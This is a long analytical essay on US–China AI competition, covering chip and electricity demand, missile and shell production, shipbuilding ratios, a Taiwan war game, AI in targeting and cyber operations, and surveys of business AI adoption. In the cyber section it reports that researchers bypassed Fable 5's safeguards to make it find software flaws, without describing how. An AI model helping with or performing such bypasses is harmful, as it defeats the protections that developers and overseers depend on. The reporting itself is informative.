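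Competition for equipment is clearest in memory chips. Krugman points out that AI companies' purchases have sharply raised prices, which hurts makers of cars and personal computers. He also says that data centres are using up scarce electricity, but doesn't measure what this has cost other industries. A fair test would compare industrial power prices near large clusters of data centres with prices elsewhere, after allowing for fuel costs. Simply comparing 2026 prices with 2025 prices would mean attributing part of the Iran conflict's effect to data centres.

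The boom may not last long enough to settle these questions. *Commercial pullback led to lower construction planning in October* (Obando, 2026) reports that an index of construction projects in planning fell 9% that month, partly because planning for data centres weakened. A single month's fall may be temporary, but if data-centre construction slows and interest rates fall without any recovery in factory building, Tabarrok's explanation will look better than Krugman's.

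### One bet or several

In *Can AI Success Cost the U.S. Its Edge?*, Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, argues that the United States could win the AI race and still lose a broader economic contest. He reports that American technology companies spent more than $350 billion on AI infrastructure in a year, compared with about $100 billion in China. But China invested an estimated $940 billion in clean energy in 2024, and it makes 70% of the world's electric vehicles and more than three-quarters of its batteries. Wu's argument is that China therefore has several ways to succeed, while the United States depends on AI meeting expectations. He adds that Washington has made this worse by cutting support for clean energy and basic science.

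The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison calls the American strategy a "cosmic bet" on AI. Ariel Levite and Athanasios Platias adopt the phrase in an essay for CFIR, a Greek council on international relations. They compare the United States to an investor who puts everything into one asset, which can bring extraordinary returns if the investor is right, and China to one who holds a portfolio, giving up some of those returns for protection against being wrong. China's investments also support one another. Batteries and magnets, for example, go into cars, drones and robots, and Goujon and colleagues expect China to become the default supplier for AI in physical machines.

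Wu's comparison has several weaknesses:

- The $940 billion includes power grids and energy storage as well as renewables. China needs much of this just to supply a growing economy, so it is not all a bet on future industries.
- The American figure covers a few private companies, while the Chinese one covers a whole sector in which the state plays a large part. Given China's excess capacity, a dollar spent there may not buy a dollar's worth of strength.
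- The Chinese AI figure is an estimate, and Wu gives no range for it. The American figure is out of date, since spending has grown much faster than the $400 billion or so he expected for 2026.
- The United States invests in many other things. By Furman's figures, private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment is still 16.1% of GDP, more than six times the AI buildout, though much of it is housing.

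Companies, rather than the federal government, chose these investments because they expected to profit from them. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. But Krugman argues that tax breaks effectively subsidise data centres, so the government has encouraged their construction.

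China's spread of investments does not guarantee success either, as Levite and Platias acknowledge. Wu calls the returns on its other industries "far less speculative", but falling profits among its electric-vehicle makers suggest otherwise. Girishankar (2026), who also thinks leadership requires competing in the full range of technologies, notes that China still cannot produce a certified jet engine.

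### If AI advances every other field

The best reply to Wu is that sufficiently capable AI could improve the other items in a portfolio, such as batteries, drugs, robots and factories, whereas better batteries do little for drug discovery. Money spent on AI would then be an investment in all of them, and a country that had spent it on today's factories might own a lot of obsolete equipment. Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* gives a small example from software, where a company can spend months engineering a way to make a current model work in a factory and then find that the next model doesn't need it.

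Whether this justifies concentration depends on how likely it is, and on how soon rivals get similar AI. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the strategies pay as follows:

| | AI transforms other fields | AI remains one useful technology among many |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on AI | 10 | 2 |
| Spread investment | 6 | 5 |

If *p* is the chance that AI transforms other fields, concentrating is better when

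10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 6*p* + 5(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 43%. But if the country that spread its investment can copy or rent comparable AI within months, it might score 9 instead of 6 in the first case. Concentrating then makes sense only if *p* is above 75%.

Wu expects AI progress to slow, as it has in most technologies, though he admits that nobody knows where AI is on that curve. Progress since he wrote has supported the view of the people he criticises. That raises *p*, but it does not settle the second part of the calculation, because Chinese models have also improved quickly.

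Transformative AI would also be worth more to a country with factories that can use it. Hyperdimensional predicts that American robots will have better software but Chinese robots will be stronger and more durable, because China makes better motors and batteries. If American companies build fewer factories during the AI boom, the United States would gain less from its bet on AI, even if the technology succeeds.

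The two countries' investments would also hold their value differently if AI disappointed. Many of the chips American companies are buying now will be obsolete within several years. Power stations, grid connections and electrical-equipment plants last for decades and would be useful to manufacturers whether or not AI succeeds, so they are the cheapest hedge for a country that wants to keep betting on AI.

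## Evidence from wars and cyber operations

In recent wars, the advantage has mostly gone to countries that can make many weapons, and AI has made some of those weapons more accurate. But no two countries with frontier models have fought each other, so these wars cannot show how much a lead in such models would help. The best evidence that a lead brings power comes from cyber operations, which need computers and skill but few factories.

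### Shells and drones in Ukraine

Russia made about 7 million shells, mortar rounds and rockets in 2025, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service. It made 400,000 in 2021 (Defense News, 2026) and 4.5 million in 2024 (Ukrainska Pravda, *Russia ramps up shell production in preparation for next war*, 2026). The growth in 2022 and 2023 came mainly from restarting idle capacity, and later growth from large investments in new production. The 2025 output cost about $12.6 billion, or roughly $1,800 a round.

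Russian forces have generally fired 10,000 to 15,000 rounds a day, or 3.7 to 5.5 million a year. Russia therefore seems to make more than it fires, though the comparison is rough because the production figure includes ammunition for tanks and infantry vehicles. Earlier in the war, it had to ration after firing most of its initial reserve of up to 20 million rounds in two years.

Ukraine has relied more on drones. In July 2026 President Zelensky said the country was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In October the defence ministry announced that its procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. The headline of Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, misstates this, because the increase was almost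 270% and was in one agency's deliveries, not national production.

Most of Ukraine's drones are small and fly short distances, so their number is a poor guide to how Ukraine compares with Russia in long-range attack drones. Russia makes about 2,000 jet-powered attack drones a month and has around 10,000 older propeller-driven ones in stock (UNITED24 Media, *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled*). Ukrainian military intelligence says that Russia has ordered more than 100,000 drones this year in the hope of exhausting Ukraine's air defences, and that it replaces missiles as fast as it fires them (Katola, 2026, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*). Zelensky expects Russia to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and similar weapons next year (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). All these figures come from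 Ukrainian sources, and Ukraine has reason to emphasise the threat because it is asking its allies for weapons.

Production has kept both Russia and Ukraine fighting but has not been enough for either to win. Russia has a much larger economy, yet it had not defeated Ukraine after more than four and a half years, partly because Ukraine can also draw on other countries' money and factories. The European Union alone paid Ukraine €1.2 billion for drones and missiles in early October.

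Neither Russia nor Ukraine builds frontier models, so their war is good evidence that industrial output matters when the two sides have broadly similar AI, but poor evidence about what would happen if one side's AI were far better.

### American missiles after the Iran campaign

The 2026 air campaign against Iran is a closer test, because the United States has the world's best AI and Iran has no frontier models. In 39 days, American forces used about half of their stocks of three important missiles and about a third of several others, according to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates how long replacing the missiles will take. The Pentagon classifies the size of its stocks, so these figures are based on budget documents and other public information.

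| Missile | Use | Fired at Iran | Recent rate | Back to prewar stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | Long-range attack from ships | More than 1,000 | Under 200 made a year | Late 2030 |
| Patriot | Air and missile defence | 1,060 to 1,430 | About 650 made a year, half for the US | Mid-2029 or later |
| THAAD | Defence against ballistic missiles | About half the stock | 96 made a year | End of 2029 |
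| JASSM | Long-range attack from aircraft | More than 1,100 | Nearly 500 ordered a year | Within about a year |

The United States fired similar numbers of Tomahawks and JASSMs, but it will replace the JASSMs years sooner. The Air Force has ordered nearly 500 JASSMs a year for the past decade, so the production lines are already running at full speed and many missiles are on the way. Tomahawk orders averaged 86 a year. Raytheon, which makes the Tomahawk, wants to be able to produce more than 1,000 a year, but missiles from the large order in the 2027 budget will only start to arrive in March 2030.

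More money would not speed up defence production much. CSIS concludes that the immediate problem is "not money, but time". American defence companies restructured after the Cold War to produce efficiently at peacetime rates, and the number of main contractors fell from 51 to five.

It is hard to see today's AI saving much of that time either. CSIS expects the Pentagon to need six months to sign a contract for the JASSMs in the 2027 budget. The first missile should arrive 36 months later and the last one 11 months after that, for a total of

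6 + 36 + 11 = 53 months.

Even if AI did all the contracting instantly, the last missile would still take 47 months. A superintelligence might shorten that time by redesigning the missile or running the factory better. But America's AI lead over China is about half a year, so the superintelligence would have to cut production times drastically before China had similar AI.

Cheaper weapons can fill some of the gap. The United States has plenty of guided bombs as accurate as a Tomahawk, but aircraft have to fly over enemy territory to drop them. Ukraine can shoot down Russian attack drones with interceptor drones that cost under $2,000, while a Patriot missile costs $3.9 million, according to Small Wars Journal. But interceptor drones cannot replace Patriots against ballistic missiles, and Ukraine reportedly has few Patriots left and wants 300 more by winter.

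### Tracing the "232 times" ratio

Americans who worry about Chinese industry often say that China has 232 times America's shipbuilding capacity. The number comes from a slide by the US Office of Naval Intelligence, which the Navy confirmed was genuine to Trevithick (2023), in *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China’s 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity*. The slide put China's capacity at about 23.25 million gross tons and America's at less than 100,000:

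23,250,000 / 100,000 ≈ 232.

Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume, so a single large container ship counts for more than a dozen destroyers. The ratio therefore mostly reflects merchant ships. The Navy told Trevithick that the slide was not meant as a detailed analysis of China's commercial shipbuilding, and it is unclear how much of America's commercial capacity the slide includes.

The same slide shows a much smaller gap between the two navies. In 2020, China had 355 warships and major support ships, and the United States had 296, a ratio of 1.2. The projections for 2035 were 475 and about 310, a ratio of 1.5.

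Matthew Funaiole of CSIS testified to Congress in July 2026 that China's share of world shipbuilding output grew from under 5% in 2000 to more than 53% in 2025 (Funaiole 2026, *Charting a New Course*). The American share was 0.11% in 2024 and effectively zero in 2025, so a ratio between the two countries' shares for 2025 would be meaningless.

Merchant shipbuilding still matters in a war, because many of China's yards build both merchant ships and warships. The 12 yards known to make warships also produced 17% of China's commercial tonnage between 2019 and 2024, and three-quarters of that went to foreign buyers. Funaiole thinks these orders help pay for the docks and other facilities that the navy also uses. In a long war China could use its yards to repair and replace ships, and its merchant fleet to carry troops and fuel.

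The United States has little spare capacity of this kind. In November 2022, 18 of its 50 attack submarines were in maintenance or waiting for it. But American ships retain important technological advantages, and South Korea and Japan together build 38% of the world's ships. As with the AI stack, China's lead looks much smaller against the United States and its allies combined.

### A war game over Taiwan

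The best-known public war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan is *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), also from CSIS. Its designers set the invasion in 2026 and ran the game 24 times, changing assumptions such as whether Japan would join the fighting. Each turn covered three and a half days. Players chose their moves, and rules based on historical data and estimates of weapons' performance determined the results.

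In most versions of the wargame, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Seth Jones reports in *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* (2023) that American forces typically fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles in three weeks, including about 4,000 JASSMs. They ran out of their roughly 450 LRASMs, which are long-range anti-ship missiles, within the first week every time.

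The Iran campaign used hardly any LRASMs but more than 1,100 JASSMs. If a war over Taiwan began in the next year or so, the United States would therefore have fewer of the missiles that the American side in the game relied on most.

The designers did not model a country with much better AI than its opponent, and they left out nuclear weapons. Better AI could affect the result by helping forces find ships and choose which missiles to fire at them. If it doubled the share of missiles that hit, 450 LRASMs would score as many hits as 900 would without it, a gain equivalent to years of production. But China could also use AI to improve its own missiles and defences, and the game doesn't show which side would gain more.

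A three-week game also understates the importance of factories. A missile ordered on the first day would not arrive before the game ended, so both sides depend on what they produced in earlier years. If the war continued for a year, China's larger industrial base would matter much more. The game is most useful for showing which shortages would appear first, and its outcomes do not forecast who would win.

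### Small models and frontier models in combat

AI has already made some weapons more effective, mostly without frontier models. Jamming often cuts a drone's radio link to its pilot just before the drone reaches its target. Ukrainian developers have written software that recognises the target and steers the drone for the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

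If the share rises from 15% to 75%, the software has the same effect as making five times as many drones. These figures are estimates, not the results of a controlled trial, and they apply only to drones that carry the software. But the models are small enough to run on cheap chips inside the drone. Developers most need video from real battles, and Britain has signed an agreement with Ukraine to use such data for developing drone swarms, Powers reports.

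AI has also changed the work of military headquarters. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, combines satellite images, drone video and other data, and marks possible targets. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) describes an Army corps that used Maven in exercises, where about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much of the gain came from image recognition and better data-sharing software, which also did not need a frontier model.

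By 2026 Maven included a frontier model. The *Washington Post* reported in March that the system, using Anthropic's Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets for the Iran campaign and ranked them by importance. This is the clearest wartime use of a frontier model so far, but nobody has published a comparison with what Maven could have done using an older or open-weight model. Finding targets faster also doesn't increase the supply of missiles, and it may lead an air force to use up its stocks sooner.

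These cases fit Ding's theory that adopting a technology widely matters more than inventing it. Ukraine and the US Army gained by connecting AI to weapons, data and trained people. Better models might change that if they could plan whole campaigns or control thousands of drones at once, but a country would still need the drones.

### Mythos and the shutdown of Fable 5

Software is the main exception, because a developer can copy it at almost no cost. A model that finds flaws in software could help a country spy on its rivals or disable their networks without building any missiles. The model still depends on chips, data centres and electricity, but the United States already has those.

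The leading example is Anthropic's Mythos 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic is describing its own product, but the claim is consistent with the British and American government tests in which the best American models got much further than Kimi K3 in a simulated attack on a corporate network. Anthropic has restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners who use it for defence. Fable 5, the public version, is the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards.

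Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The company could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considered the order the first known American use of export controls of its kind.

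The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

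The shutdown is strong evidence that Washington can control who uses American models. A single order cut off customers around the world, which no government could do with machine tools already in foreign factories. But the order also cut off American customers and gave other countries a reason not to depend on American AI.

It is much weaker evidence that the United States had a capability others lacked. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. But Anthropic had an interest in showing that the danger was small, and the government may have feared that the same technique would unlock more. Outsiders cannot check the government's reasons because, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* points out, it had not published the order.

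### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced a discovery with more obvious value to a state. Researchers at each company, working independently with unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that secure internet traffic. The weaknesses had been there since the methods were created. In their joint statement, the companies say they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026).

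The two companies did not name the affected methods or explain how they found the weaknesses. They say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected. They now plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption is imminent. The Record reported in December 2026 that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

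This is the best example so far of frontier AI giving a government something valuable without any new factories. American officials learned about the weaknesses before other governments and could decide how to use that time. If the weaknesses allow anyone to read encrypted messages, the benefit could last long after everyone switches to new encryption methods, because intelligence agencies can store messages now and decrypt them later. But the companies have not said whether the weaknesses would allow this or how much work an attack would take.

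Two companies also found weaknesses independently within months of each other, so other laboratories could probably find them too, and they now know from the announcement that there is something to look for. Anthropic and OpenAI warn that "American labs are not the only research labs". The announcement does not show that the United States has used the discovery against anyone. Officials chose to warn the public and urge a faster change of standards, which protects American networks but also prompts rivals to protect theirs.

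### How long a cyber lead lasts

A lead of a few months can be enough to protect a country if it repairs its software quickly. Suppose American models find a flaw and Chinese models become able to find it some months later. American networks are then exposed for

time needed for repairs − rival's lag.

If rival countries' models lag by six months, a company that installs a fix in two months is protected before those rivals find the flaw, but a hospital or water company that takes three years is exposed for two and a half years. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in cybersecurity, so a country's security depends heavily on how quickly ordinary organisations act on what the best models find. The calculation also assumes that China does not steal the findings, discover the flaw in another way or have better models than it has released.

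An attacker's advantage depends on whether it can do lasting damage before its target repairs the flaw or its rival catches up. Spies can use a brief opportunity to install hidden access and keep it for years. American agencies reported in February 2024 that the Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The hackers relied largely on stolen passwords and on tools already present in those networks. A short lead can therefore have lasting effects, but a country can also gain this kind of power without leading in AI.

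The argument for cyber power becomes stronger as AI improves. A much more capable model might find flaws in thousands of systems at once. If automated research also widened the gap between countries, a rival might not catch up before the leader acted. This is the most plausible way for a lead of months to give a country a decisive strategic advantage, though a rival could still keep its nuclear weapons under the control of people and equipment that hackers cannot easily reach.

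An attacker also has to exploit the disruption it causes. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian armed forces used. Russian troops still failed to take Kyiv. A superhuman hacker might have disabled far more, but Russia would still have needed an army that could exploit the outage before Ukraine restored its communications.

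## Adoption studies: how far AI has spread through firms and factories

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, although American companies build the world's best models. Critics of the AGI race think the United States is putting too much money and attention into building better models and too little into using the ones it has. They say China is doing the reverse.

### The argument that America neglects adoption

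Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the 2021 commission on AI, and the technology analyst Selina Xu made this case in the *New York Times* in August 2025. They wrote that nobody knew how soon AGI would arrive. They worried that Silicon Valley's fixation on it was "bypassing crucial opportunities to use the technology that already exists", and that America could fall behind China as a result (quoted on the blog New Savanna, 2025).

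Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, went further a month later in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2025). They doubted that superintelligence was near and expected AI to spread over a generation, as electricity did. America, they argued, could therefore make "the world's fanciest models" and still lose to countries that used AI better. They mainly wanted the government to train its employees to use AI, replace old computer systems and buy enough AI to encourage private companies to follow. They also cited industry surveys in which 88% of AI pilot projects never reached production. That figure is not as bad as it sounds, because pilots are cheap and companies run them to find out what doesn't work.

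Graylin frames the argument as a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. In Graylin's version, America is hunting the stag, superintelligence, alone, while China collects the hares, which are practical uses of AI in factories, hospitals and schools. But the game assumes that nobody can catch the stag alone, and believers in the race dispute that. American companies also benefit greatly from practical uses of AI, since they earn far more from AI than Chinese companies do.

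In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), Kyle Chan, like Kwan Yee Ng, attributes China's focus on adoption partly to its shortage of computing power. This weakens the case for copying China, because a strategy that suits a country with few advanced chips may not suit one with plenty. Chan suggests that Washington subsidise American open-weight models.

### How the doubts about progress have fared

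Horowitz and Kahn wrote that the best models still suffered from "shallow reasoning" and that GPT-5 looked like a normal advance. Their forecast has aged badly, because models have since contributed to two results that required more than shallow reasoning. Fourteen months after the forecast, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He guided the approach and found the proof with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), and a computer checked every step. In October, another Claude model had found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes a central assumption about how hard some logic problems are, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October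 2026).

Horowitz and Kahn also listed weaknesses that these proofs do not test, such as poor long-term memory and the inability to keep learning after training. An AI that makes things up does less harm in mathematics than in most fields, because a computer can reject every false step. A factory manager has no such checker for a production schedule. Horowitz and Kahn's 2025 complaint that nobody agrees where AGI begins also still holds. But a policy that depends on models improving slowly is now hard to defend.

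The other critics' arguments depend less on AI progress being slow. Schmidt and Xu said only that the timing was uncertain. Graylin's argument relies on fast imitation, not slow progress, and Chan's relies mainly on China's shortage of chips.

The studies' shared argument about adoption could hold however capable models become, because an unused model produces nothing. Graylin cites reports that American forces planned the Iran campaign with a 20-month-old version of Claude because the military had not yet certified newer ones. If the reports are right, the delay in adoption was more than three times as long as America's lead over China. The argument would weaken only if very capable models made their own adoption much easier.

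### How many American businesses use AI

The Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In mid-November 2025, 17.3% said they had used AI in the previous two weeks. The share rose to 24.6% by early October 2026 and 25.0% by 1 November, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that reproduces the Bureau's figures. President Trump's order on terminology required the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" in the last two surveys, but the answers hardly changed.

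Adoption has sped up. The share of American businesses using AI rose by 2.2 percentage points in the 24 weeks to early May and by 5.1 points in the next 22 weeks. At the faster pace, half would use it by late 2028.

AI use varies widely by sector and firm size, which the national figure doesn't show. The sector figures below come from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), except the health care figure, which comes from Kent Applied. Willison (2026) calculated the figures by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* by averaging six surveys from the Bureau's data.

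| Businesses | Share using AI | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% | May 2026 |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | May 2026 |
| Retail | About 14% | May 2026 |
| Health care and social assistance | 27.6% | October 2026 |
| 250 or more employees | 40.7% | October 2026 |
| 100 to 249 employees | 33.5% | October 2026 |
| 5 to 9 employees | 21.1% | October 2026 |

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturing, retail and wholesale trade are among the sectors lagging in AI adoption. Businesses that do use AI mostly use it for office work. About half use it for sales and marketing and 41% for information technology, while production, distribution and buying supplies are among the least common uses. Using AI to write advertisements may well be profitable, but it does not increase the output of missiles or machine tools.

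This may be changing. When the Bureau began asking whether businesses used AI in any part of their operations, manufacturers expected their rate of use to rise by five or six percentage points within six months, according to the research group EIG. Businesses' forecasts of their own AI use have become fairly reliable. In a government study reported by TechInformed, just over 20% of all businesses expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% ended up using it.

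### Why surveys of "use" disagree

Other measures give much higher numbers. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. That figure comes from Ramp, which handles payments for other companies, and its customers are probably keener on new software than most businesses. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure of 18% of firms at the end of 2025 with a survey of individuals, in which 41% used generative AI for work.

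These numbers can all be right. Much of the difference comes from whether a survey counts firms or workers. Suppose an economy has nine companies with five employees each and one with 155. If only the big company uses AI, then 10% of companies use it, but

155 / 200 ≈ 78%

of employees work for a company that does. In the Census data for last winter, the share rises from 18% of firms to 32% when each firm counts in proportion to its employees, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

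Survey wording also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the figure rose to about 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). A chart that joins the two series would show a jump caused by the new wording, not by a surge in adoption.

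Employers also do not always know whether their staff use AI. Last winter employees used AI for their work in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported that the business itself used it. Only about a tenth of the businesses that receive the Census survey respond, so despite its large size, its estimates will be wrong if firms that use AI are more or less likely to reply than others.

None of these surveys measures how much AI helps the firms that use it. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year. The forecast predates most of 2026's progress in AI, but a gain of that size would fall far short of national revival.

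### Is China ahead?

Critics of American strategy often take China's lead in adoption for granted. CSIS compares three surveys and finds that they contradict one another.

| Survey | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Regular use of AI for work | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
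| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

China was well ahead in the SAS survey, but American organisations were slightly more likely to have fully implemented the technology. CSIS at one point describes the McKinsey figures as shares of organisations, but they seem to be shares of people. In Greater China, 56% of respondents used AI regularly for work, with 25% using it only for work and 31% using it both for work and privately.

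Microsoft's estimate implies about 150 million Chinese users. A Chinese report summarised by China Innovation Watch puts the number at 602 million in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population. The Chinese count includes anyone who had used a generative AI product in the previous six months. Microsoft relies heavily on data from its own products, which are a poor guide to a country where people use Doubao and DeepSeek. The true number is probably between the two estimates, a range wide enough that either country could be ahead.

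AI use in factories matters more for national power than chatbot use, and the best Chinese figures on it are impressive but hard to interpret. China Daily's *AI powering China's industrial evolution* reports that the research firm IDC found the share of Chinese industrial companies using large models and AI agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. The share using them in several parts of the business rose from 1.7% to 35%. A fivefold increase in one year is very fast for factories, so some of it may come from differences in who answered or what they counted. If IDC surveyed mainly large companies, the closest American figure is the 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees that use AI, not the 25% of all businesses. The gap would then be small, though the American figure covers all industries and any kind of AI.

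Xinhua's *China's manufacturing digital drive reaches mass adoption stage* (2026) reports that 89.6% of major Chinese industrial firms had carried out "digital retrofitting" by December 2025. This higher figure is less useful for judging AI adoption because it measures digitisation rather than AI use. In 2021, 91% of American factories kept some of their information in digital form, but fewer than a quarter used any AI.

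Zhu (2026) describes more modest progress in *China's AI growth continues, with adoption gradually shifting toward industrial applications*, reporting that Chinese manufacturers are bringing AI into core production but are still at an early stage, held back by poor data and a lack of engineering. China also uses less cloud computing than the United States, which CSIS expects to slow the spread of AI. So China has many more factory robots than the United States, but the evidence does not show that its businesses as a whole use AI more.

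### Early losses in American factories

The most detailed study of what AI does to factories comes from Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang, Zachary Kroff and Erik Brynjolfsson, who worked with the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a compulsory survey of factories. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used some form of AI in 2021. That was before ChatGPT, so the AI was mostly machine vision, forecasting software and similar tools.

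In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), a preliminary paper, the same economists estimate how AI affected productivity. They give each plant an AI index based on how many of its functions and machines use AI, and fit an equation of the form

log(productivity) = β × AI index + other factors.

The other factors include size, industry, equipment, management and other digital technology. The index is in standard deviations, so *β* gives the effect of a plant using AI one standard deviation more than another. A *β* of −0.587, for example, means that productivity changes by

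e^(−0.587) − 1 ≈ −44%.

Better-run plants might be more likely to adopt AI, which would make AI look more useful than it is. McElheran and colleagues therefore estimated AI's effect in several ways. They also used a second dataset, covering about 55,000 manufacturing firms, to follow the same firms over time.

| Comparison | Effect of one standard deviation more AI |
|---|---|
| Similar plants in 2021 | Productivity 1.33% lower |
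| Plants that adopted because they had the expertise | Productivity about 44% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | Productivity about 2% lower |
| Young plants from 2017 to 2021 | Labour productivity growth about 2% higher |

Performance after AI adoption follows a J-curve, falling at first and later rising above where it began. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, all signs of a difficult reorganisation. Early adopters later grew faster than other firms in sales, employment and output per worker.

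The 44% loss needs careful handling. To isolate the effect of AI, McElheran and colleagues compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with plants whose managers did not. The plants without that obstacle used only about 8% more AI. If this means 0.08 standard deviations, which the method suggests, a loss of that size corresponds to a difference in productivity between the two groups of roughly

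0.587 × 0.08 ≈ 5%.

The method divides this difference by 0.08, which magnifies it about twelvefold, including any part of it unrelated to AI. The result also applies only to the roughly 3% of plants for which expertise determined whether they adopted AI. The losses of 1 to 2% are a better guide to the typical factory.

The later gains may be overstated because the figures cover only firms that survived until 2021. They exclude any adopter that went bankrupt during the reorganisation.

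Older factories suffered most. Plants at least 25 years old tended to abandon good management practices when they brought in AI, such as making sure workers knew the production targets and reviewing performance with them. This accounts for about half of their losses. The average American plant in the survey was 29 years old. China's share of world manufacturing began to rise quickly only after 2001, so its factories are probably younger on average and may lose less when they adopt AI.

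The Chinese figures from IDC and Xinhua cannot confirm this because they show only how many factories have adopted a technology, not how those factories later performed compared with similar non-adopters. If Chinese factories follow the same J-curve, many that adopted AI in 2025 could be losing productivity now and may not gain from it for several years. A country's current adoption rate is therefore a poor measure of its current industrial strength, though it may be a better indicator of its strength around 2030.

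### Do factories need frontier models?

Graylin says that "good enough" AI is what matters. The Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 scored within a few percent of the American leaders and cost about a tenth as much to use. American companies use Chinese models too. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the coding company Cursor built its own model on Kimi K2.5. CSIS points out that Chinese models therefore account for some of America's success in spreading AI.

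Most current uses do not need the best model. In Bonney and colleagues' data, 85% of the firms whose workers use generative AI use it for writing or editing, and about half use it for looking things up. Open-weight models can already do both well, and they are improving quickly. When Kimi K3 came out in July, Faster, Please!'s *Week In Review #41* put it at about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. British and American government tests of its hacking skills gave much less favourable results. If a factory takes two years to reorganise, several generations of both open-weight and frontier models will come out before it finishes.

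The better model is worth its price when mistakes are expensive. Suppose a frontier model costs $1 per task and succeeds 95% of the time, while an open-weight model costs 10 cents and succeeds 85% of the time. If each failure costs *F* dollars, the frontier model is cheaper overall when

1 + 0.05*F* < 0.10 + 0.15*F*,

which means when *F* is above $9. A bad draft of an email costs less than that, but a stopped production line costs far more. Factories also run on old software that someone has to connect to the AI, and there the gap between models can be large, as CAISI's test of rewriting software in another programming language showed.

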